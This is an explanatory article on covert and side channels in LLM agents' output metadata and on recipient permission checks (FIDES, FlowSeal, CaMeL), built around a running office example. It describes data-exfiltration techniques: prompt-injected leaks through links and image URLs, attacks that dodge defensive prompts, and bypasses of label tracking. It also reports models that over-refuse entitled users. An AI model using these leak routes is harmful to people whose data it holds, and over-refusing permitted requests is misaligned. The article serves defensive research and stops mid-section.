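# Covert channels in the output metadata of LLM agents, and what recipient permission checks can prevent

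## What are covert channels, and what counts as an agent's output metadata?

A covert channel passes information by a means that a system's designers did not provide and its access rules do not govern. Computer scientists have studied covert channels since the early 1970s, mostly in multi-user operating systems. Interest in them has returned with AI agents, which are language models that read a person's files and mail, run searches and send messages on that person's behalf. An agent can reveal a confidential fact without writing it down, because when it replies, how long the reply is, and whether it replies at all can depend on what it has read. An agent's output metadata is everything that someone can observe about its output apart from the stated content.

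For example, an AI agent might work as Ana's assistant in a small office. It can open a file that only Ana and her colleague Ben may read, which records whether Cara's team will close. The assistant also posts in a channel that Ana, Ben and Cara all read. Nobody has told Cara about the plan.

### How an agent works, and who can see it working

An agent runs a language model in a loop. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program around the model keeps a conversation history, which holds the developer's instructions, the user's task and everything that has happened since. At each turn, the program passes this history to the model as its context. The model returns either text for the user or a request to call a tool, such as a file reader, a web search or a function that posts messages to a channel. The program runs the tool,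 appends the result to the history and queries the model again, repeating this until the model produces a final reply. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes the same cycle in Codex, its coding agent.

The model only requests a tool call. The surrounding program decides whether to carry it out, so outgoing messages can be checked there, outside the model. In the simplest design, whatever a tool returns stays in the context. Once the assistant has opened the closure file, the file's text can influence every later step, including steps unrelated to closures.

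Attackers can influence those steps as well. Prompt injection uses text to make a model carry out a task other than its intended one. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) describes a direct form, in which the attacker types the instruction to the model as a user, and an indirect form, in which the attacker plants it in material the model later reads, such as a web page, an email or a tool's output. Both work because instructions and data reach the model as one stream of text, and the model has to infer which parts carry authority. In a 2024 case the paper lists, a message planted in a public Slack channel made the Slack AI assistant leak data from the victim's private channels through a malicious link.

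Training makes models better at telling instructions from data, but it does not guarantee that they always will. When Zoppi Serpa and colleagues tested 363 models against an attacking agent steered by a human, 296 disclosed a random code that their instructions told them to protect. One disclosure was enough for a model to be counted, so the result does not show that the models would regularly leak meaningful data. It is still reason enough not to rely on the model alone to keep the closure file from Cara.

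A recipient is a person or system to which the agent addresses an output. An observer is anyone who can see some trace of an output, whether or not the agent addressed it to them. Cara is a recipient of every post in the shared channel. When the assistant looks something up on the web, the website is a recipient of the request, and whoever runs the office network is an observer. Costa and colleagues point out that even a web search can have publicly visible effects, for instance on a site's visitor statistics. A system can look up recipients' permissions before it sends anything, and the recipient check does this by comparing the recipients with the people who may read the underlying data, but it has no list of observers to check.

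### Lampson's confinement problem

The idea of a covert channel comes from Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). He asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data and be sure that it passed none of the data back to the program's owner. He observed that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, generally leaves the customer no evidence.

In Lampson's list of possible leaks, the program can write to a file in its owner's directory or send its owner a message. It can also encode information in the bill for the service, which the owner has to see, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program running at the same time can detect the changes in speed. Lampson sorted these into storage that one program writes and another reads, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, "those not intended for information transfer at all", such as the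 program's effect on system load.

In that scheme, the assistant's post to the shared channel is closest to the bill. Cara is supposed to receive it, but she can learn things from its length and timing that its words don't reveal. Lampson thought that suitably restricting the form of bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but that eliminating it would be far harder.

His general remedy, which he called masking, was to let the customer determine everything that the program feeds into its legitimate and covert channels. The operating system would then enforce the customer's specification, if necessary by slowing the program down. He conceded that the overhead might be high, and suggested that customers who could accept some leakage could instead limit a channel's capacity, the most information it can carry. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner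 replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little overhead, but that closing covert ones seemed to impose an unreasonable performance penalty.

### Storage channels and timing channels

Later work divided covert channels by mechanism into storage channels and timing channels, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still lists both in its glossary. NIST defines a *covert storage channel* as a system feature that lets one party signal to another by writing, directly or indirectly, to a storage location that the second party later reads. In NIST's *covert timing channel*, the first party signals by varying its own use of a resource, which changes the response time the second party observes. Shmatikov, in *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describes a timing channel as one that conveys information through when something happens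 rather than what happens.

*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993), written for the US National Computer Security Center, gives a good example of a storage channel. Unix will not remove a directory that still has files in it. A user who lacks the clearance to look inside a directory can therefore try to remove it and learn from the error whether it is empty. A program with the right clearance could create or delete files there to control what he learns.

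Gligor kept the division between storage and timing channels only for consistency with the official evaluation criteria, and wrote that in theory "no fundamental distinction exists" between the two. In chat software, for example, the delay before a reply is at first visible only to someone who is watching. Once the software timestamps the post, the timing is recorded, and anyone in the chat can work out the delay later.

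The meaning of "covert channel" has also changed. Lampson did not count storage channels as covert. Millen reports in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that researchers came to call both storage and timing channels covert, and to treat the misuse of legitimate channels as "information hiding". Writers on agents tend to use the term even more loosely. In *AgenticOS*, a design for an operating system that confines agents, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) count call frequency, output size, timing differences and the mere presence of an interface as covert channels.

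One of Gligor's conditions, which applies well to agents, is that covert channels are worth worrying about only where a rule binds programs regardless of what their users or authors prefer. If a program may release its user's data by ordinary means, an attacker doesn't need a covert channel. An assistant that can simply tell Cara about the closure has a more basic problem than metadata. Metadata becomes a concern once a recipient check blocks the assistant from telling her directly.

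### Deliberate signals and accidental ones

Metadata can leak information in two ways, which call for different defences. In the first, a hijacked agent signals on purpose. Metere (2026), in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, designs for this case. He assumes that a poisoned document, tool result or add-on has already hijacked the agent, that an accomplice can watch what the agent sends, and that the attacker knows about the defence and will choose a signal to evade it. Such an attacker can agree on a code in advance and repeat a faint signal until it gets through. Lampson had noted that suitable coding can make a noisy channel reliable however small the program's effect on the system, provided the effect is not zero.

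Sceptics used to doubt that anyone would bother to exploit a covert channel, because it takes several difficult steps. Millen listed them: the attacker has to implant a malicious program, which must find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly to a cooperating receiver without setting off alarms. Prompt injection makes the first step much easier, since the attacker only needs to place text where the agent will read it.

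The second way needs no hijacking, because even an honest agent's behaviour varies with what it has read. This is a side channel, an unintended leak that an observer reads from a system's behaviour. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, lists timing, memory use and patterns of input and output as typical sources. (Metere instead calls every leak through timing, size or count a side channel, even when the agent produces it deliberately.) An honest agent isn't encoding a message, so the observer has to work out what a long pause means. But a defence that looks for malicious instructions will find none in the agent's own task.

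Some attacks fall between the two. Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, describe a research agent whose user has asked why influenza can be deadlier than COVID-19 among children. On a medical page, the agent follows a reference link that an attacker has added, which leads to the attacker's own site. The site offers one reference on clinical outcomes and another on biological mechanisms, and the agent picks the second. The next page offers immune response or pathogenesis, and the agent picks immune response. The agent isn't trying to leak anything, and its requests contain none of the user's words. But because the attacker wrote the options, the site's log of the agent's choices shows what the user wanted to know. When Liang and colleagues tried a more developed form of this attack on four agents, it recovered most of the concepts in users' questions.

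### How much is one bit?

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. If Cara thinks there is an even chance that her team will close, and then learns for certain whether it will, she gains one bit. If she instead gets only a clue, such as an oddly late reply, that raises her estimate from 50% to 75%, she gains about a fifth of a bit.

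Metere accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by sending or withholding a message. He aims to make leaks too slow for stealing a password or a customer record to be practical. This is sensible for long secrets, but the rate has to be very low. In Millen's example, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes at one bit per second. Slowing leaks doesn't help with Cara's question, because the whole secret is one bit.

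### The kinds of output metadata

Liang and colleagues sort what a website can learn from an agent's requests into presence, identity (which link the agent chose), frequency, order, timing and magnitude. Messages between people can also reveal information through formatting, such as spacing, punctuation, bullet points and the arrangement of fields. Formatting is a borderline case of metadata because it is part of the message, but readers usually ignore it when working out what the message states.

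Observers in different positions can see different things. The last column of the table lists what is visible to someone who carries or watches the agent's traffic, such as an internet provider, the operator of a virtual private network (VPN), or the service that translates site names into network addresses. Each of these may see only part of what the column lists. The column applies to encrypted traffic. Encryption hides the words but, as *Whisper Leak* (2025) notes, leaves the sizes and timings of data packets visible.

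| Kind of metadata | Addressee of a message | Website the agent visits | Someone on the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Whether a message arrives | Whether a request arrives | Whether there is traffic |
| Choice of destination | Which channel or thread the agent used, and who else is in it | Which of the site's own pages or links the agent chose | Which sites the agent contacts, usually not which pages |
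| Count | Number of messages received | Number of requests to that site | Number of connections and packets |
| Order | Order of messages, and of items within one | Order of requests to that site | Order in which the agent contacts different sites |
| Timing | When each message arrives | When each request arrives | When each packet passes |
| Length | Exact length | Size of what the agent submits, and how much it downloads | Approximate length, from packet sizes |
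| Formatting | All of it | Only in text that the agent submits | Only through its effect on length |

The addressee sees the most detail about a message, but only about messages that reach her, while the network observer sees little detail across a wide range of destinations. A narrow view can be enough for an attack to work, as Liang and colleagues show with an attacker who sees only the traffic to their own site.

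### Four ways Cara could learn the answer

The simplest leak is in the text of the output. Ana asks the assistant to post a summary of next quarter's plans, and the assistant draws on the closure file and writes in the post that Cara's team will close. Secret content has reached someone who isn't allowed to read it, which is what a recipient check is meant to prevent.

Suppose instead that Cara asks in the channel how many desks her team should book for the spring. The assistant opens the planning files. If the team is staying, it gives a number within seconds. If the team is closing, it consults two more documents and then writes a long, careful paragraph about how arrangements may change. Neither reply mentions a closure. But Cara has seen dozens of its answers to similar questions, so if she gets the second reply, she notices that it is longer and arrived later than usual. The evidence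 is weak, because a busy server or a harder question would also explain the delay, but she can ask about parking tomorrow and see whether it happens again.

A message can also reveal a secret just by being sent. Ana tells the assistant to check the file and, if the team is closing, to post that the spring booking is on hold. The post's text is harmless and copies nothing from the file, but it appears only if the team is closing, so anyone who knows or guesses the rule learns this from seeing the post. If no post appears by the expected time, Ana learns that the team isn't closing.

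Finally, Cara might ask outright whether her team is going to close. Last week Ben asked the same about his own team, and the assistant told the channel that it was safe. The assistant tells Cara that it cannot discuss the matter. Its refusal reveals what the file says about her team, for the same reason that the Unix error revealed a directory's contents. If the assistant had refused every question about closures, whatever the file said, Cara would have learned nothing from the refusal. Language models do not reliably refuse this consistently, even when instructed to. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues instructed their models neither to confirm nor to deny guesses about the secret code, but still found behaviour in one of them, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, that an attacker might use as an oracle to extract the code.

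## How does a check on the recipient's permissions stop a leak?

Just before a message goes out, a recipient check compares the list of people who will receive it with the list of people who may read all the data the agent used to write it. If any recipient is missing from the second list, the program around the model withholds the message. The comparison is easy, but it is hard to keep the second list correct while the agent reads, mixes and rewrites material from many sources.

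FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, keeps that list by attaching labels to data and updating them at every step.

### From a label to a blocked post

A label is a security mark that travels with a piece of data. It can be a reader set, the set of people allowed to read the data. In FIDES, tools attach the labels. When the assistant opens the closure file, the file tool returns the text along with the reader set {Ana, Ben}. A tool can put one label on its whole result or a separate one on each part, so an email's subject line and body can have different labels. Ana's request and the developer's instructions normally count as public.

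When the agent combines data from two sources, FIDES intersects their reader sets, because a person may read the combination only if they may read every part of it. Suppose Ana asks for a post about next quarter's plans. The assistant opens the closure file and also a note about office moves, which Cara may read. The combined reader set, S, is:

S = {Ana, Ben} ∩ {Ana, Ben, Cara} = {Ana, Ben}

The conversation history gets this combined label, and so does everything the model writes from then on, even a sentence that comes entirely from the note. The program cannot determine precisely which parts of its context a model used, so FIDES labels the output as if the model had used all of them.

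The model now requests a post to the shared channel, whose recipients, R, are {Ana, Ben, Cara}. The program allows the post only if R ⊆ S, which means that every recipient belongs to the reader set. Cara is in R but not in S, so the program blocks the post. A direct message to Ben with the same text would go through, because {Ben} is a subset of {Ana, Ben}. (Costa and colleagues write the condition as S ⊑ R, in an ordering where a smaller reader set counts as higher. It is the same test.)

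Rewording the text does not change the outcome, because the check uses the text's labels, not its wording. Saving a copy doesn't change it either. When a tool writes to storage, FIDES gives the new data the combined labels of the request and everything the tool read. If the assistant saves its draft as a new file and reopens it later, the draft still has the reader set {Ana, Ben}.

The check depends on accurate labels. For emails, Costa and colleagues treated the sender and recipients as the permitted readers, while noting that people may have shared an email more widely. Labels that list too many readers are more dangerous than labels that list too few. If somebody has left the planning folder open to the whole office, the file tool will report that Cara may read the closure file, and the check will allow the post.

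### What the check does after a hijack

Suppose the assistant also reads a web page where an attacker has hidden an instruction to post the closure file in the shared channel, and the model follows it. The program works out R and S as before, finds that Cara is in one and not the other, and blocks the post. The attacker's text can change what the model requests, but the model doesn't set the labels or make the comparison, so changing its request doesn't get the post past the check.

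Costa and colleagues claim only that this limits the effect of prompt injection, not that it prevents it. A hijacked assistant could still send Ben a misleading summary of the file or delete Ana's appointments, because neither action gives data to someone who isn't permitted to read it. FIDES therefore keeps a separate integrity label, which records whether untrusted sources could have influenced the data. Once an untrusted web page enters the context, FIDES treats everything the model writes afterwards as untrusted. An integrity rule then allows consequential actions, such as paying a bill, only when the request comes from a trusted context.

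The integrity rule also protects the recipient check. A hijacked agent that could edit permissions could get around the check. It could add Cara to the closure file's readers, or post in a channel that only Ana and Ben read and then add Cara to the channel. In the FIDES tests, the tools for sharing a file, adding someone to a channel and inviting a new user to the workspace all required a trusted context.

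A designer still has to decide what happens when a message fails the recipient check but passes the integrity check. In their tests, Costa and colleagues let email and chat tools send such messages, reasoning that if nothing untrusted has influenced the agent, the disclosure is presumably what the user wanted. Under that setting, if Ana's assistant had read only trusted files, it could overlook that Cara was in the channel and post the closure there, even though nobody had hijacked it. An office that worries about such mistakes needs the stricter setting, in which a message must pass the recipient check whatever the context.

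### Whose permissions count in a group channel?

Most existing access-delegation software checks one person's permissions. OAuth, the common standard for letting one application act for a user of another, gives an agent some of a single user's rights. When the agent fetches a document, the service that stores it checks whether that user may read it.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, shows how an agent can leak data to a group. A chief financial officer (CFO) has an agent answer questions in a chat channel. The agent acts with the CFO's permissions, so it can fetch salaries and include them in an answer that the whole channel reads. The CFO may read the salary data, the agent may act for the CFO, and the agent may post in the channel, but no step checks whether the channel's members may see the data.

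The recipient check treats the channel's whole membership as R, not just the person who asked. If Ana asks about the closure in the shared channel, she is entitled to the answer, but Cara would read it too. Ana therefore gets an answer in a direct message but not in the channel. South points out that agents have no standard method for respecting the permissions that all members of a channel share, and that no popular protocol supports shared agents. South thinks finer-grained access rules can help, but every implementation brings complications.

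A system could also apply the overlap earlier, when the agent reads. Before the assistant does any work for the shared channel, the program could hide every file that at least one member is not allowed to open. The assistant would then never see the closure file while working for the channel, so its replies there could not depend on the file. But the assistant also could not use the file for harmless purposes, such as finding a time for Ana and Ben to discuss it.

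Membership changes are a problem for both approaches. If a new colleague joins the channel later and can read old posts, those posts reach someone who was not in R when the program checked them.

### Why not let the model enforce the rule?

A simpler design would tell the model who may know what and trust it to comply. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works with 26 models. Each model controlled access to a resource, such as a salary database, and had a list of authorised users. It dealt with several simulated users over up to ten rounds. Some unauthorised users simply asked for the data, while others falsely claimed to be authorised, applied pressure or played a role.

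The privacy score measures how well a model withheld data from unauthorised users, and the utility score measures how well it served authorised ones. Both run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu AI, came closest to both protecting data and serving authorised users. The two GPT models in the table kept almost everything secret, but they also refused or failed many users who had a right to the data. Several models did worse in long conversations. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 by the tenth. Averages can also make leaks look rarer than they are. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a final privacy score of about 78, but it had disclosed something to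 an unauthorised user in 36% of conversations.

GPT-5.2's perfect score depended on other users being present. When Yang and colleagues reran the same conversations with only the attacker, the model leaked in 32% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, leaked less when alone with the attacker. The scenarios are synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to a real office, but a rule that holds or fails depending on who else is talking is a poor basis for access control. The chat interfaces may have contributed to the problem, because they offered no separate role for each person and the researchers had to put everyone's messages into a single user role, with names attached as text.

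Attackers can also avoid making anything that looks like a request. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) attacked a carefully written defensive prompt that tells the model to verify who is asking, and to get the consent of the person concerned, whenever it receives a request for information. In their example, Jane's agent holds Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his ex-wife Emily wants it.

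Emily can create a shared page with a blank section for Jane's professional notes, which the agent fills in as ordinary teamwork. She can post a mixture of true and false claims about Mark and ask the agent to delete whatever doesn't match its records, leaving the true ones. Or she can email the agent and ask it to reply only "completed", while a shared page contains a request to write down the details of Mark's case. None of these attacks uses prompt injection. The model does not treat them as requests for information, so it never starts the procedure in its prompt. Attacks like these extracted 43.8% to 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that earlier researchers had tried on the same defence.

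### Why labels block too much

A check outside the model avoids these failures, but it also blocks messages that contain nothing secret, because reader sets can only shrink as a conversation goes on. Suppose the assistant has read the closure file, with readers {Ana, Ben}, and then opens a note that Ana shares only with Cara. The intersection of {Ana, Ben} and {Ana, Cara} is {Ana}. From then on, the assistant cannot write to Ben or Cara about anything, because the check cannot detect which messages contain secrets.

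FIDES's main remedy is to keep restricted text out of the model's context. When a tool returns data with a stricter label than the conversation has so far, FIDES can store it in a variable and show the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the program fills in the content and its label when it makes the call.

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to send Ben the closure file and then tell the shared channel that the kitchen is shut on Friday. In the simple design, opening the file shrinks the conversation's reader set to {Ana, Ben}, so the program blocks the kitchen notice. With variables, the model receives only a name such as "file 1". It calls the mail tool to send "file 1" to Ben, which the check allows. The conversation is still public, so the check allows the kitchen notice too. If the model tried to post "file 1" in the channel, the program would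 block the post because the file's content is labelled {Ana, Ben}.

This works when the planning model does not need to know the file's contents. To summarize a file, FIDES can pass the variable to a separate language model that has no tools, and store the summary in a new variable that keeps the file's label. The planning model never reads the file or the summary.

In some tasks, the planning model needs information from the content to choose its next step. FIDES can then restrict the separate model to a fixed form of answer, such as yes or no, and record in the label that the answer carries at most one bit. A policy can allow such small answers to influence later actions, because a single yes or no cannot contain an attacker's instructions. The argument is weaker for confidentiality, because such a policy would release all of a one-bit secret like the closure.

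Another remedy is to make the labels less cautious. Costa and colleagues mention earlier work in which a system finds the messages that influenced the model's answer and regenerates the answer from those alone. The new answer then needs only those messages' labels. FIDES could accommodate this, but Costa and colleagues left it out for simplicity.

### What the checks cost FIDES

Costa and colleagues tested whether FIDES makes an agent complete fewer tasks, using AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and 36 injection tasks, in which planted text contains instructions for the agent to do something else. They compared FIDES with a basic agent that puts every tool result straight into its context, using OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both released in 2024. The table gives the percentage of user tasks that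 each agent completed without an attack.

| Setting | Basic, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic with checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES with checks (GPT-4o) | Basic with checks (o1) | FIDES with checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 48.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 75.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 37.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 17.1 | 54.3 |

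Adding checks to the basic agent cut its success on the Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20%. FIDES recovered part of the loss. With checks on for both agents, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with GPT-4o and 16 points more with o1, averaged over the four settings. The exception was travel, where FIDES did worse than the basic agent. Many of the travel tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no confidential data gets out, so the checks did not lower the basic agent's success there, while GPT-4o often mishandled FIDES's variables. Using o1, the stronger model, closed most of that gap.

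With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 injection attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, Costa and colleagues counted no successful attacks against either. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded 20 successes against the basic agent and 3 against FIDES, but the researchers discounted these after inspecting each one. Some were tool calls that the policy had stopped but the benchmark counted anyway. Others were actions the policies allow, such as creating a calendar entry with no other participants. The count of zero therefore leaves out attacks that achieved something without breaking a policy.

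These results are an imperfect guide to the recipient check. In the tests, FIDES created variables only to hide untrusted data, not confidential data, and many of the blocked banking tasks failed because the agent had read an untrusted file. The table therefore shows how much accumulating labels can interfere with an agent's work in general, but not how quickly reader sets would shrink in an office like Ana's.

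### Blocking without stopping the work

A block is less disruptive if the agent can respond to it. In the AgentDojo tests, when a tool call broke a policy, FIDES reported the violation to the model as the result of the call instead of ending the task, so the model could try another approach.

Shim and colleagues take this further in FlowSeal, the defence they propose against their own attacks. It uses a register of sensitive records that lists each record's owner, its text and the people who may receive it. The owner can fill in the register by hand, or software can infer the entries from existing access lists. When the agent reads an email or a document, FlowSeal compares the content with the register and logs which records the agent has seen. Under the intersection rule, the recipient of a summary of several records must be authorised to receive all of them.

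An interceptor, which is ordinary code outside the model, then examines every call that writes or shares something. It allows calls to destinations the owner has approved and stops calls to those the owner has blacklisted. For any other destination, it has a separate language model check whether the proposed text reveals anything from the records the agent has read. That model receives only the records and the proposed text, not the conversation, and outputs a single word, "safe" or "blocked". It gives no reason, because the reason could itself disclose something.

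When the interceptor blocks a message, it tells the agent what to do next. The agent can request access to particular records for a particular recipient, and FlowSeal passes the request to the records' owner. If the owner agrees, the agent can deliver the records. The agent can also submit a draft and get it back with the protected information removed. In Ana's office, the assistant could ask Ana whether Cara may now know about the closure, or post the summary of next quarter's plans without the part about Cara's team. Cara could still infer something from the delay or the missing part, but that is a separate problem.

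Asking for consent works only if the questions are rare. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of separate actions within seconds. A person who had to approve each one would soon approve them all without reading. FlowSeal prompts the owner for consent only when an agent is about to give a protected record to someone who does not yet have permission.

Across three benchmarks and eight kinds of attack, FlowSeal kept leakage between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items. It reduced leakage from the shared-page attack from 52.2% to 0.5%. With FlowSeal, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% under the best of the five prompt-based defences. Shim and colleagues also ran an agent on live Gmail and Notion accounts. There, the attack that asks the agent to delete false entries extracted 34.7% of the items under PrivacyChecker, an existing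 defence, and none under FlowSeal.

FlowSeal would let the kitchen notice through even after the assistant had opened the closure file, because the separate model can classify the two as unrelated. But Shim and colleagues' proof that protected data cannot reach an unauthorised recipient holds only if that model does not wrongly answer "safe". FIDES does not need this condition for its recipient check, because it compares labels in code. (Shim and colleagues write that FIDES leaves its policy enforcement to the language model, but in the algorithm that Costa and colleagues publish, the program around the model makes the check.) Shim and colleagues also exclude prompt injection from the attacks they consider, so their results do not cover a hijacked agent that writes text designed to make the separate model wrongly answer "safe".

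*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) reduces over-blocking by giving each user a separate conversation. Code outside the model first works out what each person may see. A separate model call then writes each person's reply, using only that person's context and permissions. The system never mixes the conversations, so one person's permissions do not restrict what another can receive. A final check searches every reply for protected strings and replaces any reply that contains one with a refusal.

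This system scored a perfect 1.000 for privacy on Yang and colleagues' access-control test with all four models that Fan and colleagues tried. That score is less impressive than it sounds, because the final check and the benchmark's scoring both search for the same list of protected strings, so a reply that paraphrased a secret would pass both. The utility scores are more informative. DeepSeek's rose from 0.597 to 0.989 and GPT's from 0.257 to 0.589, as the models stopped refusing people who were entitled to an answer. Even with separate conversations, DeepSeek's replies scored only 0.932 for privacy before the final check. The approach suits an assistant that answers people one at a time, but it cannot help with a single post that Ana, Ben and Cara will all read.

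### Every outgoing request is a send

A permission check can stop leaks only through the outputs it covers. FIDES checks each tool call just before the program makes it, but by default it doesn't check the agent's final reply, because it assumes the reply goes to the user who set the task. That is reasonable when only Ana reads the reply. If the reply appears in the shared channel, Cara can read it too, so the program has to check it like any other message to her. Costa and colleagues note that a designer can move the check earlier to cover final replies too.

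Checking only the final reply would be a worse mistake. In the attack where Emily asks the agent to answer "completed", the agent writes the diagnosis on a shared page but replies with only that word, so someone reviewing its replies would miss the leak.

A web address can carry data out without looking like a message. Any program that opens the address delivers the data in it to whoever runs the site. Many chat programs open links automatically to show a preview, and many mail programs load images from the web. Suppose a hijacked assistant writes to Ben and includes an image address with part of the closure file encoded in it. Ben is allowed to read the file, so the message passes the recipient check. When his mail program loads the image, the attacker's server receives the text, even though Ben hasn't clicked anything. The 2024 attack on Slack's assistant also used a link to carry data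 out of private channels.

If a message contains a link, the site behind that link is also a recipient. In their tests, Costa and colleagues added a rule to the recipient check that rejects any message containing an untrusted link, even if every named recipient is allowed to read the rest. Another option is to stop the receiving program from loading links and images automatically, but the agent's operator often has no control over that program.

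Background tool calls need the same care. FlowSeal separates calls that read from calls that write or share, and applies its outgoing check only to the second group. Opening an email is clearly a read and editing a document is clearly a write, but fetching a web page is both, because the site receives the address, including anything the agent has put in it. A web search likewise sends the query to the search engine. If a system treats these calls only as reads, a hijacked agent can use them to send out the closure file, one request at a time, without sending anyone a message.

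Under the strict rule, the reader set of any data the agent puts into a web request must include the site's operator, so in practice the data must be public. Once the closure file's text is in the assistant's context, the program must therefore block all the assistant's web searches, even one for the weather, as well as its posts to Cara. This makes it even more useful to keep the file in a variable until the assistant has to read it.

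## What does the recipient check guarantee, and what does it leave out?

The recipient check guarantees that restricted data and text computed from it reach no one outside the data's reader set. It does not stop the data from affecting what the agent does, so Cara could still learn about the closure from the fact that a harmless post appeared.

An explicit flow copies a secret, or something computed from it, into an output. In an implicit flow, the secret influences which action the agent takes, so the action reveals it. The weaker guarantee, which computer scientists call explicit secrecy, rules out only explicit flows. The stronger one, noninterference, also rules out implicit flows.

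### Two stores that look the same to Cara

Both definitions compare two versions of the office's stored data. In store A, the closure file lists Cara's team as closing, and in store B it lists the team as staying. Everything Cara may read is identical in both, so she cannot tell them apart, which we write as A ≈ B.

Costa and colleagues define explicit secrecy by repeating the same actions on a different store. Let the agent run on a store d₁, and let g be the combined effect of its tool calls on the stored data. Now apply exactly the same calls to another store, d₂. The agent satisfies explicit secrecy if, for every d₁ and d₂:

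if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)

The agent makes no new choices on the second store, so any difference that Cara sees must come from secret data that the calls moved. If one call copies the closure file into the shared channel, she sees "closing" in one case and "staying" in the other, so the agent fails the test.

Noninterference lets the agent start afresh on each store and make its own choices. If F(d) is the stored data after the agent has run on d, the condition is:

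if d₁ ≈ d₂, then F(d₁) ≈ F(d₂)

Costa and colleagues show that an agent loop with labels, like the one in FIDES, can enforce explicit secrecy. They treat the language model as a deterministic function and assume an observer who sees every change to public data. They acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of tool calls may still infer something from the agent's decisions. They also exclude timing and network packet length from their model, so the guarantee covers neither.

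### The public agenda

Suppose the assistant has downloaded the agenda of a public trade fair. Ana tells it to check the closure file and to post the agenda in the shared channel only if Cara's team is closing. The agenda contains nothing about the office.

| What happens | Store A: team closes | Store B: team stays |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant runs and makes its own choices | Agenda appears | No post |
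| The program repeats the calls from the run on A | Agenda appears | Agenda appears |
| The program repeats the calls from the run on B | No post | No post |

Explicit secrecy requires Cara to see the same thing with both stores in the second row, and likewise in the third. She does, so the assistant passes. Noninterference requires this in the first row, but there she sees a post with one store and nothing with the other, so the assistant fails. If she knows Ana's rule, she can work out the whole secret from whether a post appears.

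FIDES could allow this post. The agenda came from a website, so FIDES treats it as public but untrusted and keeps it in a variable. To follow Ana's instruction, the planning model has to read the closure file, which gives the conversation the reader set {Ana, Ben}. The model then requests a post containing the variable. FIDES attaches one label to the request and a separate label to each of its arguments:

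- The label on the message, S_message, is {Ana, Ben, Cara}, because anyone may read the agenda.
- The label on the decision to send it, S_decision, is {Ana, Ben}, because the model made that decision after reading the file.

The recipient check tests only the message, and R ⊆ S_message holds. FIDES uses the label on the decision for its integrity rule, but not to test confidentiality. (If the model had typed out the agenda itself, the text would have had the label {Ana, Ben} and the check would have blocked it.)

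*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) constructs a similar gap for an agent under attack. The agent follows a fixed plan, and its labels track data but not decisions. At one step, the agent takes one of two branches depending on a model's answer. An attacker plants text that makes the model answer 1 exactly when the user's private notes contain a 1. The attacker can then tell whether the notes contain a 1 from the branch the agent takes.

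### Checking the decision as well

To close the gap, the program could require every recipient to be in both reader sets:

R ⊆ S_message ∩ S_decision

Cara is not in S_decision, so the program would block the agenda. The channel would stay empty whether or not her team was closing, so she would learn nothing from it.

The drawback is that every later decision in the same conversation also has the label {Ana, Ben}. The assistant could no longer post the kitchen notice, even from a public variable, because the closure file might have influenced the decision to post it. Keeping the closure file in a variable would not help, because Ana's instruction about the agenda requires the planning model to read the file.

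Labelling decisions correctly is also harder than it looks. CaMeL, another defence against prompt injection, has a planning model write a program before the agent reads any untrusted data. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), an attacker tries to make such a program email an outsider only if a bank balance exceeds some amount. Because the condition depends on the balance, CaMeL labels everything inside the conditional as secret and blocks the email.

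The attacker can get around this with two yes-or-no variables that both start out public. If the balance is high, the program changes the first variable, and CaMeL marks it secret. If the first variable has not changed, the program changes the second. When the balance is high, the second change never happens, and because CaMeL only labels changes the program makes as it runs, the second variable stays public. But its unchanged value shows that the balance is high, and the program can use it to decide whether to send the email.

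### A proof that covers decisions

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value, conversation and decision has a label. They proved a form of noninterference for all programs in the language, including those a model writes while the agent is running. They checked the proofs with Lean, a proof assistant, and the theorems are about the same interpreter that runs the agents.

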